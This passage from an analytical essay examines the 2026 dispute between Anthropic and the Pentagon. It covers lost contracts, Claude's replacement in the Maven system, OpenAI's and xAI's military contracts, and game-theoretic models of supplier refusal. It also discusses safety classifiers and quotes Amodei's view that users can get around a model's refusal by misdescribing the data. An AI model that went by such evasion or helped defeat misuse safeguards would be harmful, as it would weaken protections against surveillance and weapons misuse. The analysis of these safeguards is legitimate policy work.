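Anthropic had a reason to choose high estimates because it had to show serious harm to get the emergency order it was requesting. Four days earlier, Amodei had assured the public in *A statement from Dario Amodei* that the designation left the "vast majority" of customers unaffected. The two accounts are compatible, since Amodei was describing the designation's legal scope and Rao was estimating what nervous customers would do. Rao's estimates also assumed that the penalties would stay in force.

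### Known losses

The dispute with the Pentagon had already cost Anthropic some business. One partner switched from Claude to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, and Anthropic lost more than $100 million in expected revenue. A financial technology company cut a $10 million contract to $5 million and blamed the "situation" with the Pentagon. Another customer paused a $15 million contract, and the dispute disrupted negotiations worth about $180 million in total with financial institutions. These amounts come to roughly $300 million, but only the first two were clearly lost, and the financial institutions may have signed later.

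The hesitation of banks and payment firms, which are not obvious defence contractors, supports Rao's view that the fear would spread beyond the Pentagon's suppliers. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it. Rao said an investor had told him that the Pentagon was contacting companies in the investor's portfolio about their use of Claude, which is unlikely to have reassured them.

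Capital Brief reported that defence technology companies began to drop Claude in March. 1789 Capital, a venture capital firm associated with Donald Trump Jr., abandoned an investment of hundreds of millions of dollars in Anthropic because of the dispute.

The March injunction suspended the broadest penalties after less than four weeks, so the forecast of multiple billions was never tested. The narrow forecast was closer to what happened, because the Pentagon still excludes Claude from its own systems and Anthropic has presumably lost most of the revenue from that work.

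### Seventeen billion dollars in a quarter

Anthropic's revenue rose to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November. Revenue grew by about 144% from the first quarter to the second, which was the first full quarter after the penalties, and by about 47% from the second to the third.

PBS News' *Anthropic files for potentially the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reported that the company filed publicly for a stock market listing on 26 October. The shares began trading on 19 November, in what the Associated Press described as the largest initial public offering on record. The flight of capital that Rao feared did not happen. Investors had valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February, shortly before the penalties, and the market valued it at about $1.75 trillion by the end of the first day of trading.

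Anthropic may still have lost sales because of the dispute, since nobody knows what it would have sold otherwise. The growth rates imply revenue of about $33 billion for the first nine months of the year. If the dispute had reduced that revenue by $3 billion, outsiders could not have told from the accounts. The slower growth in the third quarter is equally hard to interpret, because the company was much larger by then and had switched off its newest models for more than two weeks in June.

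Anthropic may also have lost less than the cancelled contracts were worth. It mainly blamed its third-quarter operating loss on expensive short-term contracts for computing power, which suggests it was struggling to serve all its customers. When one customer left, Anthropic could probably use some of the freed capacity to serve another.

Anthropic warns in its prospectus, the document that describes a company to potential shareholders, that the dispute could continue to harm it. Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) reports that the company expects a risk of "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and that customers might delay purchases, decide against them or demand extra contractual protections. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) quotes a warning that the company "may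 experience material revenue losses" because of the government's actions. Companies have good legal reasons to tell investors about every risk they can think of, so these warnings are weak evidence of how much the dispute has actually harmed Anthropic. But customers could plausibly demand extra protections. A hospital that builds its record-keeping on Claude, for example, might reasonably want a right to cancel if the government acts against Anthropic again.

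### Support from customers and rivals' staff

The refusal also won Anthropic some goodwill. Claude reportedly became the top free app in Apple's US App Store just after the deadline. Free downloads bring in little money unless people subscribe, and a rise in the rankings may not last.

Support from other technology companies probably mattered more to business customers. On 10 March, the day after Anthropic sued, Microsoft supported its request for a restraining order in Microsoft's *[Proposed] Brief of Amicus Curiae* (2026). Microsoft sells Anthropic's models and the ban on dealings would have affected it, so it was also protecting its own business. But it sells to the Pentagon too, and took some risk by publicly siding against it. A Microsoft spokesperson said the company could keep working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defence, according to ARY News' *Pentagon designates Anthropic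 a supply chain risk*. This statement gave smaller firms a precedent to follow.

Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies also filed a brief arguing that the penalties would discourage "professional debate" among the people best placed to understand how the technology could be catastrophically misused. Such sympathy presumably helps Anthropic recruit researchers, who are scarce and can choose their employer, but no public figures show how much.

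### Removing Claude during a war

The Pentagon decided to remove Claude just as the United States was going to war with Iran. The attack began within a day of the deadline, while Claude was still built into the Maven Smart System. *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (Ticong, 2026) cites a CBS News report that the military kept using Claude after Trump's order.

The Pentagon's continued use of Claude did not breach the order, which gave it six months to stop. But that use is hard to reconcile with Michael's later claim in court that Anthropic might well sabotage an operation. The department can answer that it had no replacement ready.

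The removal order of 5 March gave the department 180 days to comply, until about the start of September. It covered every Pentagon system and network and required the restriction in all current and future contracts with defence companies, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Some units moved quickly. On 20 March, Marine Corps colonel Arlon Smith said the Corps would not use Claude in Maven, according to Janes' *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*.

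Finding a new supplier was much faster than replacing the model. OpenAI announced its agreement within hours of the blacklisting, as Scientific American reported, but Maven contained many prompts and workflows that its developers had built with Claude. A prompt is a written instruction to a model, and a workflow chains several such steps together. Two models can respond differently to the same prompt. For example, if the new model ranked reports by date where Claude had ranked them by urgency, the next step would receive the wrong list. Engineers therefore have to rewrite and test each workflow for the new model on classified networks, where relatively few people have clearance to work.

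In early June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). A week later, according to Fortune (2026), it announced that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models. Hegseth wrote that the department had kicked Anthropic out "forever". The two-thirds figure doesn't account for how important each workflow is, and the Pentagon probably moved the easiest ones first.

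The administration was less united than Hegseth's post suggested. Curi (2026) reported in September that a senior Pentagon official had restated the ban despite remarks by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick (*Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

On 5 October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products and that Claude was no longer in Maven. inews24's *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등* (2026), a Korean summary of the BBC report, explains that the department had planned to finish by the end of August but was late because Claude was built into so many systems. It puts the delay at about two months, which seems too long because the BBC's report appeared only five weeks after the target date. Meanwhile, the military had increased its use of OpenAI's tools.

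### What the Pentagon lost and gained

In late March, insiders told Axios that Claude was "vastly better for warfare" than any other model. They thought ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok could need months to come close. The insiders were anonymous and may have had an interest in the outcome, and no public data compares Maven's performance before and after the change. If the insiders were right, the units that gave up Claude in March had a worse tool for a while. Units that kept it until a replacement had passed its tests may have lost very little. The long phase-out and Amodei's promise to keep Claude available during the change therefore protected the Pentagon from much of the harm from its own decision.

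The switch still took time from engineers and testers during a war. Contractors also bore costs. Trade associations told the court that their members had contracts terminated and partnerships frozen, and had to rebuild products they sold to the government because Claude had helped make them. Some of these companies had no part in the dispute, and they will presumably try to recover the expense through higher prices.

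The associations also feared that the government could treat their members the same way. That fear could make commercial technology companies, which the Pentagon has spent years trying to attract, more reluctant to sell to the military. The largest AI suppliers have shown little sign of such reluctance so far. Eight companies had agreements for classified networks by 1 May.

In return, the Pentagon gained a real military benefit by ending its dependence on one supplier. It announced in June that it would no longer be "single-threaded to one AI provider". But it could have signed up the other suppliers and kept Claude, which would have given it one more model to fall back on.

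### Who can afford to refuse

Anthropic could afford to lose the Pentagon because it sold mostly to other customers. The public sector business it expected in 2026 was worth a little over $500 million a year, less than 1% of its current annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. A specialist such as Anduril, which builds weapons and surveillance systems for armed forces, has no comparable civilian business. If the Pentagon excluded Anduril as a contractor and subcontractor, the company would lose most of its market, and it could sell few of its products to anyone else without government permission. Such a company may object to a particular use just as strongly as Anthropic, but the Pentagon knows that the company cannot easily give up its business.

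Anthropic's owners also have little power to overrule its managers. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company controlled by the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake generally appoints the majority of the board. Shareholders who would rather have the military revenue can do little except sell their shares. This structure took its final form with the listing, so it cannot fully explain the decision in February, but it would make another refusal easier.

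Earning little of its revenue from the government protects a company only if the penalties are limited to government purchasing. Anthropic's forecast of multiple billions in losses depended on customers who feared for their own contracts. The ban on dealings with Anthropic also threatened its access to chips, cloud hosting and its largest investors, because the companies involved also sell to the Pentagon. Anthropic had the money to sue within ten days, and it won an injunction before most customers had to choose between it and their government contracts. A start-up with a few months of cash might have run out of money while waiting for a ruling, even if it had no government customers.

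## OpenAI and xAI accept Pentagon contracts

OpenAI and xAI agreed to let the Pentagon use their models on classified networks for all lawful purposes, the terms Anthropic had refused. xAI has given little public explanation. OpenAI published part of its contract and argued that its safeguards would protect people better than Anthropic's restrictions had.

### OpenAI's path to the contract

OpenAI's terms of service banned "military and warfare" uses until 2024, according to *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026). In June 2025 the company won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million to build prototypes for office work and for combat. The department committed just under $2 million of this at the start (Breaking Defense, 2025). ChatGPT was soon available on the military's unclassified networks, but OpenAI stayed off the classified ones. It later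 said this was because its safeguards were not ready.

On 23 February 2026, a source quoted in Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) thought OpenAI and the Pentagon were "not close to getting a deal". Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) reports that Altman told employees on the evening of 26 February that OpenAI shared Anthropic's opposition to mass surveillance and autonomous lethal weapons. He announced a deal with the Pentagon the next day, hours after the government acted against Anthropic.

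In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI gave two reasons for signing. It thought the American military needed strong AI because potential adversaries were adopting it, and it wanted to calm the conflict between the government and the AI companies. It asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms and to try to settle with Anthropic. At a staff meeting described by Fortune (2026), one of OpenAI's national security officials blamed the breakdown with Anthropic on Amodei, saying he had offended the department's leaders, partly with his blog posts. If that was the real obstacle, a more diplomatic company might get similar limits without a conflict.

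Hegseth signed the supply chain risk designations four days after the deal, although OpenAI had told the government it opposed them.

### The contract's wording

OpenAI named three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions, such as a "social credit" system that scores citizens. The contract is looser, allowing "all lawful purposes", subject to the law, operational requirements and established safety protocols. The model may not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

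The weapons limit in OpenAI's contract applies only where another rule requires human control. Pentagon Directive 3000.09 does not require a human decision on each attack. If the Pentagon approved a drone that chose its own targets within a set area, the clause might not prevent an OpenAI model from directing it.

The original section on surveillance also relied on existing law. It required intelligence work to comply with the Fourth Amendment and the main surveillance statutes, and ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. It barred domestic law enforcement except as allowed by law, including the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of soldiers as police.

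Limits like these have some value because, as Tillipman pointed out, a supplier can treat a violation of the law as a breach of its own contract. They would be worth more if they fixed the rules at the date of signing. OpenAI says its models must stay within the standards in force at signing even if the law or Pentagon policy later changes. The published wording only partly supports this. It cites the directive by its 2023 date in a sentence about testing weapons, but the sentence on human control refers to law and policy in general, with no date. Unless an unpublished clause settles the matter, the Pentagon could argue that a new policy changes what the contract allows. This became a practical question in June, when the president ordered an update to the directive.

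### The revisions of 2 March

Many of OpenAI's employees and customers disliked the deal. Some employees questioned it publicly, and Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* reports that ChatGPT uninstalls rose nearly 300% in the following days, though the people who left may still have been a small share of users. Altman told staff that the company "shouldn't have rushed" and that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to Fortune (2026).

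On Monday 2 March, three days after signing, OpenAI announced two new sentences in the contract. Under the first, the model "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans, in keeping with the Fourth Amendment and other laws. In the second, the department agrees that this prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans. The ban also covers "the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

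The words about commercial data matter most. The original contract mentioned only "private information", which left the Pentagon free to use personal data bought from brokers (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Amodei had worried about this, telling his staff that near the end of Anthropic's negotiations, the Pentagon had offered to accept the company's terms if it deleted a phrase about the "analysis of bulk acquired data". If he is right, OpenAI quickly obtained part of what the Pentagon had refused Anthropic.

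The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" made the protection in OpenAI's contract only partial. Lawyers told the Financial Times that such terms leave room for the government to watch Americans incidentally, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*. If an analyst had a model search the purchased location records of 50 million phones for anyone who met a foreign agent, the analyst would not be deliberately tracking any particular American, but the model would examine the movements of millions of them. Anthropic's phrase was about analysing bulk data, so it would probably have covered this search.

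OpenAI also announced that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use its services without a new agreement. This limit may protect Americans more than the new sentences do, since it keeps the model away from the agencies that do most of the department's surveillance. But OpenAI said the department had "affirmed" the limit and did not publish a clause containing it.

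The quick revision is some evidence that a supplier can improve its terms after signing, but OpenAI was in an unusually strong bargaining position that weekend. The Pentagon had just banned the model it relied on and would have been embarrassed to lose the replacement too.

### How the safeguards are meant to work

OpenAI defends the deal by saying it has three kinds of protection beyond the contract's list of prohibited uses. It argues that other AI companies had weakened their models' safeguards for national security customers and relied mainly on usage policies. This is a fair criticism of Anthropic, which had no technical means of enforcing its military policy.

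OpenAI's models are deployed only in the cloud, which means they run in data centres and not on "edge devices" such as a drone's onboard computer. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on board. That is true of a weapon that must keep fighting after an enemy cuts its radio link, and this need is one of the Pentagon's main reasons for wanting autonomy. The argument is less convincing for a weapon that stays connected, because a model in a data centre could in principle choose targets and send them over the network. OpenAI can enforce the cloud-only limit itself by never handing over the model.

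OpenAI uses the term **"safety stack"** for safeguards, such as classifiers, that it runs and can update. The company says it keeps full discretion over them and will not supply models with the "guardrails off". If so, OpenAI can block a request without first proving a breach of contract.

OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the government use the models, and cleared safety researchers stay "in the loop". An engineer might notice misuse that no classifier could detect. But a contract amendment that Biddle obtained describes the engineers' job as helping government employees set up and use the system, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations. Nothing in the published text lets them stop a use they object to. They could report it to OpenAI, but secrecy rules would limit whom they could tell. Microsoft had the same problem with its Israeli employees.

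OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the department breaks the terms. That threat has been less credible since 27 February, when the government showed how it may treat a supplier that the military depends on. Americans whose data the Pentagon analysed could hardly enforce the contract, since they would not know what it says or how the military was using the model.

### "Safety theater"

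Amodei attacked the deal in a 1,600-word memo to Anthropic's staff, which The Information published on 4 March. He wrote that safeguards of this kind were "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater" in military use. He explained that a model cannot determine whether a person will review its output before a weapon fires, whether the data it analyses comes from Americans or foreigners, or whether somebody bought that data or collected it with consent. Users can often get around a refusal by misdescribing the data.

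Amodei also described a similar offer from Palantir, which had proposed a classifier that would supposedly block certain uses. He concluded that Palantir thought Anthropic's problem was unhappy employees who needed placating. A person familiar with OpenAI's plans told The Information that OpenAI was not working with Palantir on its Pentagon contract.

Amodei's technical argument is strong against filters, because the disputed uses depend on facts that may not be in the prompt. It is weaker against cloud-only deployment, which does not require the model to recognise anything, and against cleared staff, who can learn facts that the model cannot. The argument also applies to Anthropic's own position, because if a classifier cannot tell that a customer is watching Americans, a supplier that relies on a contractual ban will also have trouble finding out.

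OpenAI and Amodei each identified a weakness in the other's approach. A supplier could combine the two approaches by asking for a clear ban and monitoring compliance as well as it can. OpenAI says it did this. Its published safeguards go further than Anthropic's, but its published bans are weaker because they mostly cover uses that other rules already prohibit.

In the rest of the memo, Amodei called Altman's public statements "straight up lies" and accused him of making it easier for the administration to punish Anthropic. He claimed that the administration disliked Anthropic because the company had not donated to Trump or praised him. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had reportedly given $25 million to a political group supporting Trump. The donation does not show why the Pentagon signed with OpenAI, and Amodei wrote the memo within hours of losing a customer to OpenAI, a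 competitor. He later apologised for the memo, which had annoyed even some of Anthropic's sympathisers, according to Fortune (2026).

Jeremy Lewin, a senior State Department official, wrote that OpenAI and xAI had accepted the same "compromise that Anthropic was offered, and rejected", according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*. He described it as a mix of references to existing legal authorities and agreed safety mechanisms. This description fits OpenAI's original text, but the two sentences about surveillance came later.

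### What remains secret

OpenAI has published only excerpts of the contract. Two days after the March revisions, Connie LaRossa, OpenAI's policy lead for national security, said that the terms of the safeguards the company had already announced "are still being negotiated".

The Intercept later sued for the Pentagon's AI contracts and obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. The government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's 27 February amendment, so outsiders cannot tell whether it gives OpenAI any right to check how the military uses its models.

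The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a released version of the contract that would have required OpenAI to test and refine special models for national security with "minimal refusal rates". A separate document shows that both sides signed an agreement to this version's contents on 6 February. OpenAI replied that the text was an early draft, and that it had rejected the phrase and the Pentagon had removed it. A government lawyer first confirmed that the released version was the final contract, withdrew that confirmation hours later, and eventually said it was not final. The Pentagon then stated that the phrase appears in no active contract with OpenAI.

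The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the released papers was marked as a draft. The government had not supplied the corrected document when The Intercept published the story on 8 September. The amendment of 27 February keeps the heading of the section where the phrase had appeared, but the text is blacked out. On either account, somebody at the Pentagon wanted a model that would rarely refuse. If OpenAI's account is correct, the company got the Pentagon to drop a demand for weaker safeguards, which is evidence in OpenAI's favour.

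### New principles in July

OpenAI published a broader set of rules in July 2026. Its *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) applies them to the company's existing Pentagon work and describes February's restrictions as consistent with them. However, the new wording on weapons is looser than the red line OpenAI announced in February.

That red line was "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems". In its July principles, OpenAI objects to systems that find and attack targets "without appropriate levels of human authorization". It adds that appropriate judgement "does not require a human decision on every discrete system action", but people must make informed decisions about what kind of target the system may attack, where and for how long. A weapon that picked its own targets within those bounds could pass this test, although it would count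 as autonomous under the Pentagon's directive. OpenAI would give targeting systems extra scrutiny but does not rule them out.

The principles are more specific about surveillance. They cover everyone within a government's jurisdiction and oppose using AI to retaliate against people for exercising their rights, or to infer people's sensitive traits and use those traits against them. They also oppose letting a model decide automatically that someone meets the legal standard for surveillance or arrest.

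OpenAI also seems less confident about monitoring. In February it said its cloud deployment would let it "independently verify" that nobody crossed its red lines. The July principles say that in some highly sensitive settings its "visibility may appropriately be limited", and they give more of the responsibility to government oversight bodies. In August OpenAI started a programme to help such bodies develop expertise (*Strengthening democratic oversight in national security*). This fits its view that democratic institutions should set the limits, but those institutions need to know the terms of the contracts. In a letter to Hegseth dated 6 July, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained that the Pentagon had given Congress almost no details of its AI contracts.

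OpenAI has not withdrawn the February red lines. A spokesman repeated them to The Intercept in September, and Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still listed them in late November. There is no public case of OpenAI blocking a military request, accusing the department of a breach or suspending its access. The Pentagon may have respected the limits or never needed to cross them, or a dispute on a classified network could have stayed secret. The military used OpenAI's tools more as it removed Claude, so any weakness in the limits now matters more than it did in February.

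### xAI and the other suppliers

xAI agreed to "all lawful use" before OpenAI did. By 23 February it had signed a deal to put its Grok model on classified systems. It did not answer Axios' questions about the agreement, and unlike OpenAI it set out no red lines or safeguards of its own when the deal became public. Lewin's remark suggests that the contract contains some safety mechanisms, but not what they are.

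None of the xAI or Google documents released to The Intercept has an oversight section like the one in OpenAI's classified agreement. But the government had not yet released xAI's and Google's contracts for classified networks, so The Intercept was comparing OpenAI's classified agreement with the other companies' earlier ones. The missing section is therefore weaker evidence of a difference than it first appears.

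On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for "lawful operational use" on its classified networks. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX (which by then owned xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. These companies supply different things. Nvidia is best known for its chips, Amazon and Oracle mainly host other companies' software, and Reflection had not publicly released a model when Warren wrote her letter. A host or chipmaker usually knows less than a model's developer about what the model is doing, so it may give up less control by accepting the same clause.

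Warren asked whether all eight companies had accepted identical terms, whether OpenAI's had changed since February, and whether the Pentagon had offered anyone narrower language than it offered Anthropic. She also cited a New York Times report that officials hoped the new deals would push Anthropic to drop its objections. OpenAI's request for the same terms for everyone could have a similar effect, because a weak shared standard makes a company that wants stronger limits look unreasonable. A shared standard keeps the Pentagon from using one supplier's concessions to pressure another only if it contains limits the suppliers can enforce.

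### Civilian agencies

The nearest civilian equivalent was the "any lawful Government purpose" licence in *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the draft clause that GSA issued in March. The draft would have affected far more companies than the Pentagon's deals did. The law firm Baker Botts gave the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would have had to certify that the developer of the underlying model complied with the whole clause, even though it used the model under standard online terms it could not negotiate.

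The June revision pulled back from the broad licence, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) described the revised clause on 20 July, when it was still a proposal. By then the Pentagon had made "any lawful use" its standard for AI suppliers, but the GSA had not done the same for civilian agencies.

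## Whether one company's refusal changes what happens

Nine weeks after Anthropic refused the "any lawful use" clause, the Pentagon had agreements with eight other companies for its classified networks. Many people conclude from cases like this that refusing is pointless, because the customer gets what it wants from a rival and the company that refused loses the revenue and its say in how the customer uses AI. Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) described OpenAI's deal as a buyer finding a more agreeable contract elsewhere. The argument is much older than AI. In an example by the philosopher Bernard Williams, a chemist called George hears that if he turns down a job in weapons research, a keener man will take it.

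### When a rival would supply the same thing

The argument depends on more than whether a rival exists, and a simple calculation can show what else matters. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose a customer will use a company's product harmfully, and count the harm the product would do without safeguards as 1. Let

- p be the chance that a rival supplies the customer if the company leaves;
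- r be the harm from the rival's product relative to the company's own;
- s be the share of the harm that the company's safeguards would prevent if it stayed.

If the company stays, the harm is 1 − s. If it leaves, the expected harm is p × r. Leaving therefore lowers harm only if

p × r < 1 − s.

Suppose a rival is 90% likely to take the company's place (p = 0.9) and would do 70% as much harm as the company would without safeguards (r = 0.7), perhaps because the rival's product is less capable. The expected harm is then 0.63 if the company leaves and 1 − s if it stays, where s is the share of harm its safeguards would stop. The company should therefore leave if s is below 0.37. For example, leaving is better if the safeguards would stop a fifth of the harm, since staying would result in expected harm of 0.80, but staying is better if they would stop half, which lowers that figure to 0.50.

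If the rival is careless and r = 1.3, leaving results in expected harm of 1.17. That is more than the company would cause with no safeguards at all, so leaving always raises harm.

Even if a rival is certain to replace the company (p = 1), leaving helps if the rival's product would do less harm than the company's own product with its safeguards. For a company that accepts "any lawful use" and also agrees to loosen its filters, s is close to zero, so it can cite replacement as a reason to stay only if p × r is at least about 1.

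### Estimating the three numbers

The chance of replacement rises quickly with the number of suppliers. If seven rivals each had only a 30% chance of accepting, and decided independently, the chance that at least one would accept would be about 92%. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026), published a week before the deadline, reported that a senior official was confident two other labs, apparently OpenAI and Google, would agree to "all lawful use". Sources familiar with the talks thought this was much less clear. Their doubts made little difference to p, because the Pentagon needed only one supplier to agree.

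The relative harm, r, depends on the use. A less capable model probably finds fewer people in a surveillance database, which puts r below 1. In targeting, a less accurate model may pick out the wrong building, which could put r above 1. If the anonymous insiders were right that Claude was much better for warfare than its rivals, replacing it may have reduced the harm from surveillance and increased the harm from targeting.

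Suppliers also disagree about how much the same safeguard prevents. The Decoder reports that Anthropic briefly reviewed and rejected the cloud-only deployment that OpenAI relies on, partly because the Pentagon is trying to move computing power closer to the fighting. The two companies' stated red lines are nearly identical, according to The Next Web (2026). They could still reach opposite decisions because they have different estimates of how much cloud-only deployment prevents.

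Companies make these estimates about themselves, and they have a commercial reason to believe that their own safeguards work and that their rivals are worse. If two rivals both believe this, at least one is wrong. Suppose one company's product does 1.3 times as much harm as the other's, so that the more harmful company's r is about 0.77. With p = 0.9 and no safeguards on either side, that company would lower the expected harm by leaving. If it wrongly thinks its rival is more harmful, it will stay and believe that staying is the responsible choice.

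### Delay, precedent and other uses

The inequality leaves out time. Suppose a rival needs the first six months of a two-year contract to take over, and the customer does no harm in the meantime. With r = 0.7, the expected harm from leaving falls from 0.63 to about 0.47, so the company should leave unless its safeguards prevent at least 53% of the harm. Even with r = 1.3, the expected harm falls to 0.88, so a company with very weak safeguards should leave.

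Suppliers that leave tend to help the customer avoid the delay their exit would cause. Google kept working on Maven for nine months after it decided not to renew, and Anthropic offered to keep Claude running until the Pentagon had a replacement. There were good reasons for this, including the safety of soldiers who relied on the software, but a handover that causes the customer no difficulty prevents very little. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview is the clearest case of a company gaining time, though about two weeks later OpenAI was selling a model with similar results on one important test.

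A refusal can also influence what other suppliers do later. Amazon and Microsoft withdrew facial recognition from police within days of IBM, and IBM's announcement may have made that easier. Customers may respond to refusals by demanding contracts that, like Nimbus, limit a supplier's right to leave.

Leaving has drawbacks that the inequality doesn't include. The company loses its influence over what the customer does next, perhaps with a much more capable product. It also stops supporting uses it has no objection to. Amodei put the disputed uses at only 1 to 2% of the military's total. One of Axios' sources expected people on unclassified networks mainly to make PowerPoint slides a bit faster. If the harmless uses are valuable, leaving has to prevent more harm to be worthwhile. Microsoft mostly avoided this problem because it could end a few services and keep the rest, whereas under "any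 lawful use" the supplier must accept every legal use or none.

### Two suppliers facing the same demand

A rival's decision may depend on what it expects the company to do, so p is not really fixed. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two suppliers face the same demand for unrestricted use. If both refuse, the customer settles for a restricted contract that earns each supplier 4. If only one accepts, it gets 10 − c, where 10 is the value of the whole unrestricted contract and c is the downside of accepting, including resignations, lost customers and the supplier's own objection to the use. The supplier that refused earns nothing and suffers a penalty, so it gets −P. If both accept, they share the work and each gets 5 − c.

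| c | P | Accept alone | Both refuse | Both accept | Refuse alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 3 | 4 | −2 | 0 |
| 7 | 3 | 3 | 4 | −2 | −3 |

With c = 2 and no penalty, each supplier does better by accepting, whatever the other does. It gets 8 instead of 4 if the other refuses, and 3 instead of 0 if the other accepts. So both accept and get 3 each, although each would get 4 if both refused, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

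A supplier that objects this strongly (c = 7) and faces no penalty does better by refusing, whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival refuses, and 0 instead of −2 if the rival accepts.

With a penalty of 3, however, a supplier that refuses alone loses 3, which is worse than the 2 it loses if both accept. It will therefore accept if it expects its rival to accept, but it will still refuse if it expects its rival to refuse. The result depends on what the two suppliers expect of each other.

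If its rival refuses, a supplier should refuse when c is above 6, but if its rival accepts, it should refuse only when c is above 5 + P. The penalty, P, matters only in the second case because it applies only to a supplier that refuses alone. With c = 7 and P = 3, a supplier should refuse if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to refuse. If P is 6, it needs to think this is more than 80% likely. The threat of a penalty can therefore lead both suppliers to accept, even though neither is ever penalized.

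When Anthropic refused, it had little reason to expect other companies to join it. xAI had accepted the terms by 23 February 2026, and Hegseth had threatened his penalties on the 24th. In the game, a supplier in that position refuses only if c is greater than 5 + P. Anthropic told the court that giving up its limits would undermine its founding purpose, which is consistent with a very high c. OpenAI's and Google's decisions are harder to interpret, because a supplier with a low c would accept with or without a threat.

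Employees can make it harder for their company to accept uses they consider unsafe. Fortune (2026) reports that nearly 900 employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter urging their leaders to refuse the same two uses that Anthropic had refused. Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work since 2024, resigned over the company's Pentagon deal. A letter signed at two companies can put pressure on both, and managers at each can see that their rival is under similar pressure. In this case the pressure wasn't enough, and both companies signed deals with the Pentagon.

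A company can also avoid the penalty by never becoming a supplier. Four trade associations warned the D.C. Circuit in TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026) that technology companies would "rationally recalculate" whether selling to the government was worth the risk. The penalty would make existing suppliers more compliant, but if enough companies decided not to sell, the Pentagon would have fewer alternatives the next time a supplier refused.

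### Refusing together

The obvious solution to both the prisoner's dilemma and the copying game is for the suppliers to agree to refuse. A credible assurance that the other will refuse would be enough in the copying game, but in the prisoner's dilemma each supplier would still be tempted to break the agreement. With eight suppliers, a single defector could ruin it, and a customer able to run an open-weight model on its own machines would need no supplier's consent.

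Such an agreement might also be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Felstead (2025) explains in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. But courts usually treat agreements between competitors to fix prices, limit output or divide up customers as illegal "per se", without considering their benefits. A joint promise not to sell unrestricted models to the Pentagon could look like a limit on output or a boycott.

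Felstead applies these rules to a proposal for AI companies to pause development when a model fails a safety test. The analysis carries over fairly directly to refusing a use:

- A company that decides on its own is safe, because there is no agreement. Courts have also refused to treat competitors as conspirators merely because they watch and follow each other.
- An agreement between companies carries a considerable risk of per se condemnation.
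- If each company instead makes its own contract with an independent auditor, and promises to stop when the auditor reports a danger at any of them, a court might still see a joint limit on output. But the companies would have a better argument for the rule of reason.
- Companies that all stop because a law requires it do not violate competition law.

IBM, Amazon and Microsoft seem to have stayed within these rules in 2020. They announced different policies, and there is no public sign that they had agreed on them.

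Good intentions may not protect an agreement. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that engineers should not compete on price because doing so would endanger the public. The court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy" of competition law, as quoted in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020). In 1990 it condemned a boycott by lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had refused to take court-appointed criminal cases until the city paid them more. That boycott closely resembles a joint refusal by AI companies, since the lawyers were also withholding a service from a government to change its terms. But the lawyers wanted more money, while AI companies that refused together would probably give some up. In the game above, each would earn 4 instead of 5 before counting the cost of accepting. A court might find this difference important,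 but no company can be sure in advance that it would.

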